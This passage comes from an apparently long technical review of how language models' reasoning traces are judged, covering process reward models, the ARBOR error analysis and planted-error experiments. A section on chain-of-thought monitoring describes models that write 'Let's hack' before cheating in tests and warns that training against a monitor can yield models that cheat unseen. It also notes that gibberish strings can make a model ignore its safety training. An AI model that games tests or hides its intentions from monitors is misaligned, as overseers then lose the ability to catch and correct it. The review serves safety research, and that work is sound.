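where $\mathrm{Sol}$ means that the model's output solves the task. Nothing here requires $PA$ to make sense to a reader. Strings that look like gibberish can get a model to ignore its safety training, so unreadable text can clearly have large effects. If the tokens in a trace help in this way, then marking them for logical errors is a category mistake, although the paper doesn't use that phrase.

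Much of the evidence comes from the group's own experiments, in which right answers often followed invalid traces and models still learned from traces taken from other problems. The group also questions whether a longer trace means more thinking. It trained a model on complicated mazes and tested it on empty grids, where the path is trivial. The model failed, often after writing extremely long traces, and in many cases it reached its length limit.

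Kambhampati and colleagues are partly worried about how traces affect people. In one of their studies, participants who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the trace or a summary of it. The group therefore wants trust to come from verifying the solution. Developers could then optimise the trace's tokens purely for accuracy, even if the tokens no longer formed words.

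The paper warns that making traces readable can reduce accuracy, citing a drop when DeepSeek fine-tuned its model on curated traces. The first version after that change scored 59.0% on AIME, down from R1-Zero's 77.9%. But DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the dataset, and after more training the finished R1 reached 79.8%. On graduate-level science questions, the finished R1 scored 71.5%, below R1-Zero's 75.8%. R1's training differed in several other ways, so none of these figures isolates the effect of readability.

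The objection also allows more checking than the paper's title suggests. It exempts tool calls, because a command that deletes a file has consequences outside the model and may be irreversible. It also exempts research into how the tokens help the model, which would include measuring a step's effect with rollouts. Kambhampati co-authored *interwhen*, which is consistent with the objection because it tests partial solutions without grading the thoughts behind them.

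The paper is least convincing on R1-Zero's "aha moment". It argues that the word "wait" can't signal a sudden realisation, because the model has no internal state that could change, and its next pass differs only in having one more token of input. But something in the model's computation made "wait" likely at that point and not earlier. Research suggests that models' internal states can indicate, before the text does, whether an intermediate answer is correct.

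### Text, internal states or extra computation

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, draws on that research to argue that researchers should study the internal states first. The paper, from April 2026, compares three hypotheses:

- **Latent:** the work happens mainly in a sequence of internal states, and the text is a partial report of it.
- **Surface:** the work happens mainly in the written text.
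- **Serial compute:** what helps is the extra computation, whatever form it takes.

These explanations imply different results for the puzzle. If the model relies on the text, changing step 5 to "a = 4 and b = 5" should change the answer to 45. If it relies on the extra computation, replacing the steps with an equal number of meaningless tokens should still give 36. If it relies on internal states, altering the state that holds the digits should affect the answer more than altering the text.

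Most experiments can't separate these possibilities, because asking a model for a chain of thought changes the text, the internal states and the amount of computation all at once. Wang compares methods that target each of the three at a matched cost. For each task, the table gives the most accurate kind of method across three models and its lead over the runner-up:

| Task | Winner | Lead (points) |
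|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K-Platinum) | latent | 1.9 |
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | surface | 2.3 |
| Search-heavy mathematics (MATH) | serial compute | 3.4 |
| Writing code (HumanEval+) | no clear winner | 0.6 |

On school mathematics, damaging the text while preserving the relevant internal state also did 4.9 points less harm than damaging the state while preserving the text. Wang concludes that the latent view is the best default but doesn't claim that it holds for every task, so the conclusion is milder than the title. The leads are also small, and the surface methods won on HotpotQA in a set-up that made the written retrieval plan part of the task.

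The main text makes no recommendation about rewards and doesn't directly imply one. Even if the written reasoning is only a report of the process behind the answer, the same network produces both, so rewarding better reports might improve that process, or it might improve only the reports.

Nwadike and colleagues, who want traces judged for validity, answer this kind of doubt by arguing that most outsiders need an external record of a leading model's reasoning because they can't inspect its internal states. They agree that reasoning can be internal. Stephen Hawking could reason as well after he lost his speech as before, though other people had less access to his reasoning. If the external record is imperfectly faithful, they argue, researchers should measure the problem and reduce it. One test is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Several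 groups have trained models so that their answers depend more on their steps.

This research plan is sensible, but people may still trust misleading traces in the meantime. A better reply to the charge of a category mistake is that a step's validity doesn't depend on where it came from, as with the proofs checked in Lean. When the task is to write a proof, the steps are the solution, so following Kambhampati's advice to verify the solution means checking every step.

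### A trace as a window on intentions

The safety argument is more hopeful about what the trace can reveal. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers can learn about a model's intentions from its trace because they haven't trained the trace to look good. Its 41 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Training on human approval teaches a model not to show bad intentions in its answers. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards the trace only for its contribution to the answer, so the trace can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Models that cheat in tests often write "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" first, and a monitor can flag such lines before the model acts.

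"Chain of Thought Monitorability" gives two reasons why a model might reveal its plans in its reasoning. The model may tend to think out loud, a habit that training could remove. Or it may need to, because a long enough calculation doesn't fit into a single pass through the model, so it has to use the text as working memory. The second reason is more reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that the text will include the incriminating part, and some harmful acts take little thought.

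Suppose a developer penalises every trace that contains a plan to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and the penalty alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Korbak and colleagues also worry that rewarding valid steps, a particular style or a shorter trace might make the text a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision.

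Rewarding only the answer doesn't fully protect the reasoning trace. With enough outcome-based training, the trace might drift away from readable English, since nothing rewards clarity. Training answers to look good can also affect the trace, because the same weights produce both. If developers use a monitor to find loopholes, fix them and train again, over several rounds they may end up favouring models whose cheating the monitor misses, even if its output never feeds into the reward.

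These arguments are compatible with evaluating steps, and Korbak and colleagues ask developers to do more of it. They suggest having a model rate how clear a trace is, changing parts of the trace to see whether the answer depends on them, and testing how often monitors catch misconduct. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) puts part of this into practice with a prompt that any capable language model can use. The prompt measures legibility (whether a reader can follow the trace) and coverage (whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A developer can track both scores without using them as a reward.

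The objection to rewards isn't absolute either. Its proponents accept that a developer might reasonably tolerate a small loss of monitorability if process supervision made a model much better aligned. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) goes further and trains models to write traces that help a monitor predict their behavior. Monitorability improved across several settings, but it is unclear how well the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion. The paper also warns that recent models can do more without written reasoning, which weakens monitoring regardless of the reward.

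### Where the arguments part ways

All three arguments favour rewarding the answer, but they give different advice about other uses of step judgements:

| Argument | Diagnosing errors | Choosing among answers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | useful if the judge is accurate | PRMs can help | reward answers while step judges are costly and easy to fool |
| Meaning | test what a step does; don't trust how it reads | verify the answers and ignore the traces | reward answers, even if the text becomes unreadable |
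| Safety | encouraged, especially for signs of bad intentions | compatible, if the choice doesn't feed back into training | avoid rewarding the trace unless the benefit justifies the loss |

When a PRM picks the best of 64 solutions for a user, the model that wrote them doesn't change, so the safety objection doesn't apply. But if the developer then fine-tunes the model on the selected solutions, the PRM's scores become a training signal and the objection applies, even if nobody calls the scores a reward.

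The sharpest disagreement is over whether the trace should stay readable. Kambhampati's group would accept a trace made of vectors that correspond to no words if that raised accuracy. Korbak and colleagues say such a model may leave nothing to monitor, and they want developers to weigh that loss before adopting the design.

The arguments would also fail for different reasons. A step judge that needed few resources and that models couldn't fool would answer DeepSeek's main complaint, but it wouldn't show that the steps produce the answer. It also wouldn't reassure someone who reads traces to find a model's intentions, because a model can write a flawless derivation and leave out the goal the result served.

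## Do errors between choices reach the answer?

Judging only the choices is safe if a model catches or drops the mistakes it makes while exploring. If those mistakes affect the answer, a judge has to look for them. In the 2026 ReasoningFlow study, only 14.4% of faulty steps carried through to a wrong answer, but this figure doesn't measure the share of wrong answers that rest on an error. For example, if one of a trace's ten errors makes its answer wrong, only 10% of the errors carried through, but the wrong answer still rests on an error.

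### How ARBOR tracks a solution

Measuring both shares requires a record of what each step does to the solution so far. ARBOR, which Li and colleagues released in October 2026, keeps such a record in three stages.

First, a parser (the language model Qwen3.8-27B) assigns each step one of seven operations:

- DERIVE adds a result.
- ASSUME opens a hypothesis.
- VERIFY records the outcome of a check.
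- PRUNE closes a line of reasoning.
- CONFIRM commits to an answer.
- RESTATE repeats a result without deriving it again.
- META covers remarks without content, such as "let me think".

The parser also converts the step's content to a fixed format, so two ways of saying that Bob lives in house 5 produce the same output. Its accuracy was at least 89% on every task.

Next, an ordinary program applies these operations to a tree. Each node holds a result, together with everything the model has established on the way to it. The path from the root to the committed answer shows which results the answer was built on. At each node the program can consult three oracles, which are exact tests:

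- $\text{sound}(v, f)$: does result $f$ follow from the rules and what holds at node $v$?
- $\text{viable}(v)$: can the model still reach a correct, complete solution from $v$?
- $\text{accept}(a)$: is the committed answer $a$ correct and complete?

In the two-digit puzzle, the guess of 27 would be an ASSUME. Its node isn't viable, so the retraction that closes it is justified. The algebra is sound, and 36 passes the last test. The false subtraction would be a VERIFY with the wrong outcome.

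In the third stage, fixed rules compare each step with the tree as it stood before that step and flag eleven types of failure. Four are types of repetition, three of "underthinking" (leaving something that could still succeed), and four of unsupported deduction. No rule penalises a guess just for being wrong.

### Two errors in logic puzzles

The first comes from the logic-grid trace discussed earlier. At step 66 the model splits the problem into two cases. At step 86 it leaves Case 2, although that case could still lead to the solution, and at steps 87 and 88 it derives the result of step 68 again in different words. At step 90 it makes a false deduction that contradicts the assumption defining Case 1. It rightly rejects Case 1 at step 112.

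The error at step 90 is therefore in a line of reasoning that the model dropped. A judge who checks only choices could ignore the error, unless the rejection at step 112 relied on it.

In a second trace, which went worse, the model first supposes that Carol is in house 4 and infers that Bob must be in house 5. It notes that clue 5 forbids this and correctly rejects the case. Then it supposes that Carol is in house 6, and four steps after citing clue 5, it puts Bob in house 5 again. It correctly finds that this arrangement satisfies clue 13 but doesn't reread clue 5, and Bob is still in house 5 when the trace ends.

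### What each failure costs

Li and colleagues ran ARBOR on 11,718 traces by Qwen3-8B from three tasks: logic grids, the Game of 24, and planning problems such as restacking blocks. The table gives two measures for each failure type. The odds ratio compares the odds of a wrong answer in traces with and without the failure, for the same task and trace length. The last column gives the median share of a trace's tokens assigned to a single failure. For an infeasible derivation, these tokens are everything the model later builds on it. For an abandonment or a false rejection, they are everything until the model returns to what it left.

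| Failure | What the model does | Odds ratio | Region (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation | derives a result again | 0.98 | 0.3 |
| Derive after prune | works from a hypothesis it has rejected | 0.66 | 0.4 |
| Redundant re-verification | repeats a check when nothing has changed | 0.37 | 0.3 |
| Subgoal churn | returns to a subgoal without progress | 1.28 | 0.3 |
| Branch abandonment | leaves a hypothesis that could still succeed | 1.07 | 20.8 |
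| Subgoal abandonment | drops an achievable subgoal for good | 1.24 | 46.7 |
| Post-answer attempt | keeps searching with a correct solution in hand | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| Premature finalization | commits to an answer that its results or the task contradict | 10.12 | 4.9 |
| Infeasible derivation | derives something its results don't permit | 2.90 | 2.6 |
| False rejection | rejects a workable hypothesis for a false reason | 0.87 | 37.5 |
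| False verdict | misjudges a check against its own results | 1.70 | 0.4 |

If a trace without an infeasible derivation has a 20% chance of ending in a wrong answer (odds of 0.25), an odds ratio of 2.9 means that a trace with one has a chance of about 42% (odds of 0.725). Hard problems could cause both the infeasible derivations and the wrong answers, but the link was stronger (an odds ratio of 4.57) when Li and colleagues compared traces on the same problem. The link wasn't statistically clear on logic grids alone. Only 82 of those traces ended in a wrong answer, because when the model failed on logic grids, it usually ran out of tokens.

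The ratio of 10 for premature finalization is partly a result of how ARBOR defines the error. ARBOR flags a commitment when the answer fails the acceptance test, so a wrong final answer can trigger the flag by itself. For commitments that the model made midway and later revised, the ratio was 2.11. It fell to 1.41 in comparisons on the same problem, which is compatible with no effect.

False rejections barely changed whether the answer was right, although they had looked like the greatest danger for a judge of choices, and they didn't make the model more likely to run out of tokens. The Game of 24 and the planning problems often have several solutions, so a model that wrongly rejects one can find another. A logic grid has only one solution, but the data include too few wrong answers to show how much a false rejection matters there. Some of the work counted in the 37.5% would have been necessary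 anyway, since the region covers everything the model did before returning to the rejected hypothesis, and it returned in only about 5% of cases.

Some failures were failures of choice. Depending on the task, between 15% and 31% of unsuccessful traces contained a complete correct solution, but the model either gave a different answer or ran out of tokens. These failures are hard to see in the low ratio for post-answer attempts, because a model that has found a correct solution usually ends up giving it.

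Words such as "alternatively" don't reliably indicate bad choices. In half of the steps flagged by these switch words, the model abandoned a line of reasoning that could no longer succeed. Penalizing the words would therefore discourage sensible switches too.

Four language-model researchers checked samples of the flagged steps. They confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions that ARBOR flagged, compared with 9% of the steps that a process reward model (PRM) scored lowest. The PRM had learned from mathematics solutions and had no oracles, so this comparison is a better test of ARBOR than of PRMs in general. The researchers confirmed only 32% of the flagged abandonments, so the figures for abandonments are less reliable.

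### Few errors get through, but they matter

The most useful numbers for deciding what to check concern infeasible derivations:

| Share (%) | Logic grids | Game of 24 | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible derivations that the model never checked | 59.1 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| Infeasible derivations that passed the model's first check | 36.2 | 31.7 | 29.1 |
| Infeasible derivations that the first check caught | 4.7 | 24.1 | 30.8 |
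| Infeasible derivations on the path to the answer | 6 | 14 | 9 |
| Wrong answers with one on their path | 35 | 65 | 79 |
| Right answers with one on their path | 15 | 1 | 13 |

The model caught fewer than a third of these errors at its first check, yet at most 14% ended up on the path to the answer. Most of the others did not because the model abandoned the line of reasoning that contained them, often without noticing the error. The few that remained accounted for most of the wrong answers in two of the three tasks.

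A model's own check when it makes a choice is weak protection against errors. In the Game of 24, 66% of premature commitments rested on an infeasible derivation, and 67% had passed a check of the result the model committed to. Models also sometimes repeated steps they had correctly rejected. In the planning task, 14.9% of these repeated steps ended up on the path to the answer, compared with about 1% or less in the other tasks.

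As with the ReasoningFlow figures, the path misses errors that led the model to abandon a line of reasoning, so the 6% to 14% probably underestimates the errors that affected an answer. Other wrong answers had no infeasible derivation on their path. Some plans stopped short of the goal, and in some traces the model misread a clue and then reasoned correctly from the misreading.

### Planting errors on purpose

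ARBOR's figures are correlations. To test whether a bad step causes a wrong answer, researchers can plant one and let the model continue. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started models' traces with one of four kinds of text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, or a wrong solution to the right question. They gave mathematics, science and coding problems to five R1-Distill models, which are smaller models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

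All four kinds lowered accuracy, by as much as 92% of its original level. When asked, the larger models could almost always tell that a thought was irrelevant, but they often followed the same thought when it appeared in their own trace. The researchers read 30 failures by the largest model after a short irrelevant opening. In 28, the model continued with the irrelevant topic. It reconsidered at least once in 29, but only to check details of the wrong problem.

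Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after wrong solutions and full-length solutions to altered questions, where accuracy rose by 15 to 34 points but still reached at most about half its normal level. An explicit instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

This is a harsh test, because the planted text was written in advance and could be an entire solution leading to the wrong answer. A gentler test gave almost the opposite result. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct traces from nine open-weight models and altered each trace at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Most changes affected a single step, for instance by adding a wrong inference or a false mathematical fact. Each model then continued its own altered trace eight times. In most conditions, more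 than half of the eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem.

Recovering from a wrong inference made most models' traces about 9% to 32% longer, and one model wrote almost five times as much. Models often recovered by expressing doubt. Rewording the trace without changing its meaning removed some of that doubt and lowered accuracy. Early changes did more harm than late ones. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports a substantial drop in accuracy after altering only the answer that the first step reached.

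The two experiments are compatible. A model can usually recover from one bad step in the middle of its own sound reasoning, but often not from a whole line of someone else's bad reasoning. However, von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already shown it could solve.

Planted errors may also be easier to overcome than natural ones. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6. On grade-school problems, R1-Distill models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the trace left the mistake uncorrected and reached a wrong conclusion. A judge of the written steps would have expected those answers to be wrong.

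Without planted errors, this kind of recovery almost disappeared. At most 1.9% of all traces went from a wrong conclusion to a right answer, which is no more than about 11% of the traces with a wrong conclusion. A model tends to make its own mistakes on problems it finds hard, and it may not be able to notice them. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the natural errors of a small reasoning model often began early and spread through steps that were locally coherent. A judge who compared each step only with the one before it could miss these errors.

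Noticing an error also isn't always enough to fix it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) identifies detection as the main bottleneck for four models with ordinary instruction training, but they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was.

### Dropped lines stay in the text

When a model abandons an attempt, the text remains in front of it and can influence what it writes next. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, tested this on 80 wrong traces by DeepSeek R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b. They cut each trace off after a failed attempt and sampled eight continuations, then did the same with the attempt removed or replaced by a short summary. The accuracies in per cent were:

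| Model and attempt | Kept | Removed | Summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, first failed attempt | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| R1, last failed attempt | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed attempt | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed attempt | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that failed attempts bias the reasoning that follows. A judge who follows only logical links could miss this, since a failed attempt could bias later steps without supporting any of them.

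But the experiment probably overstates the damage. The difference in accuracy between "removed" and "kept" is how much the chance of success fell over the failed attempt, which is the attempt's advantage with the sign reversed. All these traces ended in wrong answers, so the chance of success had to fall somewhere, and a typical stretch of them would probably show a drop. A fair estimate would also include traces that succeeded after a failed attempt. The summaries are better evidence that the text itself matters. For R1, replacing the attempt with a summary recovered most of the lost accuracy, although it barely helped for gpt-oss-120b's first attempts.

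### Answers forced from partial traces

Interrupting a model partway through its reasoning can also show when an error starts to affect the answer. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut traces at every tenth of their length and made the model answer immediately. They tested five open-weight models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and the broader MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions).

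On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace. Replacing the trace with random text, or with reasoning about another question, gave little or no benefit. But on 7% to 11% of the questions, the model started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. On MMLU-Pro the share was 4% to 5%. Some of the right starting answers were presumably lucky guesses, since GPQA Diamond has only four options, so a switch to a wrong answer doesn't always mean that an error in the reasoning overrode something the model knew.

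Ballon and colleagues also gave a weaker model's partial trace to another, usually stronger, model in cases where the weaker model's answer at that point was wrong. On GPQA Diamond, the results across pairs of models were:

| Second model's response | After 20% of the trace | After 80% of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right, answering at once | 21–34% | 16–25% |
| Right, after more reasoning | 43–68% | 26–50% |
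| Same wrong answer, after more reasoning | 15–33% | 30–57% |

More reasoning helped, but the second model became more likely to repeat the wrong answer as it was given more of the first model's trace. The questions that the first model still had wrong 80% of the way through its trace were probably harder too, which would explain part of this trend. Even so, further reasoning doesn't reliably correct a model's earlier errors.

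### What this means for a judge of choices

Under the narrow reading, evaluators check only the choosing step, so they still need to be able to test the answer directly. Without that test, they would miss the infeasible derivations behind many of the wrong answers.

The wide reading, which also checks what each choice relies on, does much better. At least 86% of infeasible derivations were off the path to the answer, so a judge who could identify the path would have far less to check. The judge would still need to examine the grounds for rejections, although on these tasks a missed false rejection would mostly have wasted tokens. Judging every step finds the same important errors, plus roughly 6 to 16 others for each one on the path. The extra errors are useful for studying how a model reasons, but most are of little help to a user deciding whether to trust the answer.

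These results all come from fairly small open models. ARBOR's exact oracles exist only for puzzles with a finite set of possibilities, and Li and colleagues tuned the parser to the Qwen3 family. Increasing model size doesn't clearly remove the problem, since infeasible derivations became rarer between the 1.7 and 8 billion parameter versions but not between 8 and 32 billion. The leading models may still behave differently.

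### An experiment for open-ended tasks

In open-ended work, there is no reliable way to check whether an abandoned idea could have succeeded, and even locating the relevant error is hard. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), the researchers gave a strong model the whole trace and a reference solution, and it often attributed failures to errors in abandoned attempts instead of errors in the final derivation.

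Researchers could settle the question by correcting errors the model made on its own and seeing what changes. Specialists would read traces from a strong reasoning model on tasks such as long proofs or medical diagnoses, without knowing whether the answers were right. They would mark each error and record whether any later choice, including a rejection, relied on it. The model would then continue from two versions of the trace, one with the original error and one with a minimal correction in the same style. Other specialists would grade the results without knowing which version they came from.

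The traces would have to include successes as well as failures to avoid the bias in the test of failed attempts. With 200 errors and 20 continuations of each version, there would be 8,000 answers to grade, so the specialists' time would be the main expense.

If correcting errors that no choice relied on left the success rate unchanged, the wide reading would be enough for judging answers. If the corrections raised the success rate, those errors would be doing harm in ways a judge can't trace, and skipping them would be unsafe. The narrow reading would also require testing whether judges who saw only the choosing steps could identify the choices that the corrections changed.

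## How well do judges find faulty steps?

Checking fewer steps only helps if the judge can recognise a faulty one. When the steps are written in ordinary prose, the judge is nearly always another language model. If it misses an error or reports one that isn't there, the mistake carries over into the training labels, choice of answer or diagnosis that depends on its verdict.

### Classifiers and generative judges

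Most of the process reward models (PRMs) described so far are classifiers, which read a solution once and output a number for each step. A classifier is fast, but it gives no reasons and can't spend longer on a difficult step.

A generative judge writes its own reasoning before giving a verdict. A classifier might give the false subtraction in the two-digit puzzle a score of 0.10, while a generative judge might write that 72 - 27 is 45 and then label the step incorrect. The judge in *GenPRM* (2025) also uses code to check each step. *ScalePRM* (2025) includes an intermediate design that writes a verdict on each step but no reasons.

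To rank solutions, developers need to turn a written verdict into a number. If the judge gives the words "yes" and "no" the raw scores $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, the usual formula is

$$r = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

A lead of 2 for "yes" gives a score of 0.88, and a lead of 6 gives 0.998. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process Reward Models That Think* that one word is usually far ahead in practice, so the scores cluster near 0 and 1. This makes it hard to rank two solutions that both look right.

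### Three tests

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the test behind several earlier results, contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade school to olympiad level. The judge has to name the first faulty step or report that there is none. At least three people with doctoral-level training labelled each solution. The researchers kept a solution only if three of at most five labellers agreed, and discarded about 30%. Even among the flawed solutions they kept in the hardest subset, the first three labellers agreed only 47.8% of the time. Finding the first error is therefore hard for experts too, and the filtering removed the most debatable cases.

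The score combines two accuracies. Let $a_{\text{err}}$ be the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and $a_{\text{ok}}$ the share of error-free solutions it accepts. On the grade-school problems, Math-Shepherd's PRM had accuracies of 32.4% and 91.7%, so its score was

$$F_1 = \frac{2\, a_{\text{err}}\, a_{\text{ok}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{ok}}} = \frac{2 \times 32.4 \times 91.7}{32.4 + 91.7} \approx 47.9.$$

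A plain average would have been 62.1. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number, and a judge that accepts everything scores zero. This F1 differs from the usual one, which combines precision and recall.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to introduce particular kinds of fault, including contradictions, missing conditions, false claims made with great confidence, redundant steps and circular reasoning. The benchmark contains 6,216 cases. People scored 83.8 and the best model 68.8. One of Qwen's PRMs scored 71.8 on false statements but only 49.0 on redundancy, which is understandable because a redundant step can be true.

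DeltaBench is the only one of the three built from long reasoning traces. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) divided 1,236 traces from early reasoning models, averaging 4,418 tokens, into sections that each cover one subtask. People marked whether each section contained an error, helped to reach the answer, changed strategy or reflected on earlier work. The judge has to find every faulty section, and its score is the usual F1, averaged over traces. GPT-4-turbo scored highest, at 40.8. It found 57% of the faulty sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty.

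These scores date from 2024 and early 2025. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the scores are a better guide to what makes the task hard than to how well today's best judges do.

### ThinkPRM: learning from 1% of the labels

Khalifa and colleagues built a generative judge, ThinkPRM, from open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Without further training, these models were unreliable judges. Changing a few words in the instructions could move the ProcessBench score by three or four points. Sometimes a model solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, or repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. For one model, accurate checks mostly used fewer than 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones used 7,000 or 8,000.

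The training has three stages:

1. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, writes several checks of each solution from PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels. Each check ends its discussion of a step with a verdict.
2. A filter keeps a check only if it has the right format, isn't too long, and agrees with the human label on every step. Sampling continues until 1,000 checks have passed. They cover about 8,000 labels, or roughly 1% of the set.
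3. The researchers fine-tune each judge on these checks. For the largest, this takes four and a half hours on one processor.

The smallest judge gained more than 70 points on the two hardest ProcessBench subsets. Much of that gain probably came from learning to finish and give a usable verdict. In a more informative comparison, ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than a classifier that the team trained from the same base model on all 712,000 labels.

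The 1% figure slightly understates how many human labels were used, because the filter also needed labels for solutions whose checks it rejected. Those labels improved the judge. When the researchers filtered checks only by whether the last verdict matched the correctness of the answer, they kept 128,000 checks instead of 65,000, but the resulting judge was substantially worse at guiding a search.

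### StepWiser: rewarding correct verdicts

*StepWiser* uses rollouts instead of human labels, and reinforcement learning instead of a fixed set of checks. The model that solves the problems marks off its own steps, called chunks. Sixteen rollouts from the end of chunk $i$ give an estimate $Q_i$ of the chance of success. The researchers compare several rules for turning these estimates into labels, including

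$$\text{absolute: good if } Q_i > 0, \qquad \text{relative: good if } \frac{Q_i}{Q_{i-1}} > \gamma.$$

The absolute rule works like Math-Shepherd's hard label, so it labels the puzzle's false subtraction good. The relative rule does too with a threshold $\gamma$ of 0.8, because the step lowers the invented chance of success from 0.8 to 0.7, a ratio of 0.875. An error would have to lower the chance of success further to be labeled bad.

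The judge then reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, writes an analysis, and gives a verdict. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Training compares four attempts at each judgement, so the judge learns nothing when all four reach the same verdict. This happened so often that the larger judge stopped improving after about 200 rounds, until the researchers adjusted the algorithm to keep its verdicts more varied. They also balanced the good and bad labels, because otherwise a judge can get most of the reward by approving nearly everything.

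To see which parts of the method mattered, the team trained judges with some of them removed. With the relative rule, the average ProcessBench scores were:

| Judge and training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, ordinary training | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Written reasoning, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |
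| The same without balanced labels | not reported | 47.9 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of the small judge's gain. The larger judge gains about as much from written reasoning as from reinforcement learning, presumably because the model reasons better to begin with.

The best version used labels that combined the chance of success with the change in that chance. It scored 61.9, or 64.1 with a majority vote over eight verdicts. The same judge scored only 53.8 with the absolute rule, so labels that reflect the change seem closer to what experts call an error.

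*StepWiser* also fine-tuned the small judge on a fixed set of filtered checks, much as ThinkPRM does, but that judge scored only 23.1. One likely reason for the difference is that ThinkPRM started from reasoning models, while StepWiser's judges started from ordinary ones.

The StepWiser judge can also help a model while it solves a problem. When the judge rejected a chunk, the model discarded it and tried again, up to five times. This raised the larger model's accuracy on MATH problems from 73.3% to 79.0%, compared with 76.7% with a classifier as the judge. The main drawback is that producing the labels took about 14 days on eight A100 processors for the larger model.

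### Finding errors without labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, from May 2026, trains a judge with neither step labels nor known answers. To test whether step $j$ is the first error, the method inserts a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after step $j$. It then reads off the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to those signs. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, the score for step $j$ is

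$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+.$$

For a solution with no errors, the score is the sum of $\log p_t^+$ over all steps. Suppose the model assigns the plus sign a probability of 0.3 after the puzzle's false subtraction and 0.9 after every other step. Then $S(1)$ is -2.30, $S(2)$ is -0.46, and the no-error score is -1.73, so the method picks step 2.

Scoring one solution at a time this way gives a weak judge. The researchers therefore put many solutions into one prompt, so that the marked solutions serve as examples for later ones. They train a PRM to choose the error positions that make all the signs in the batch most probable. The score can be misleadingly high when every solution has its error at the same position, so they correct for this. Training raised the average ProcessBench score from about 37 to 48. The method relies on the language model's existing ability to detect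 errors, so it may well miss a faulty step that the model rates as correct.

The same PRM did about as well as others at choosing among eight answers (best-of-8). It averaged 60.1% over three mathematics benchmarks, while nine supervised PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have scored 69.1%. Math-Shepherd's PRM and a Qwen PRM trained on human labels both averaged 60.4%, although their ProcessBench scores were 31.5 and 56.5. Best-of-8 scores are therefore a poor measure of whether a PRM can find errors.

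### Why judges fail

**Length and difficulty.** On DeltaBench, the scores of general language models fell markedly as traces grew from 1,000–3,000 tokens to 4,000–7,000. PRMs scored lower overall, but their scores varied less with length because they score one section at a time. Longer traces tend to come from harder problems, and judges do worse on harder problems even when the solutions are short. On ProcessBench, Skywork's larger PRM dropped from 70.8 on grade-school problems to 21.0 on the hardest subset, while OpenAI's o1-mini dropped only from 93.2 to 82.4.

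**Poor strategy.** Most models on DeltaBench were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3 scored 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge only the choice of a hypothesis, because a bad choice is often a strategy error that contains no false statement.

Judges could also mistake planning or reflection for errors. ProcessBench counts unwarranted assumptions and missing justifications as errors, so a judge that applied this standard to a reasoning trace might reject a tentative guess such as "Perhaps it is 27". PRMBench penalises redundancy and circular reasoning, but a model may be right to recheck a result or return to an earlier idea.

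There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. PRMBench includes correct solutions by QwQ, an early reasoning model, and PRMs scored 95.3 on these on average. They evidently don't flag everything a reasoning model writes, but those solutions had only about 14 steps. DeltaBench labels reflections and changes of strategy, so researchers could use it to count false alarms on them, but He and colleagues' main results don't report these separately.

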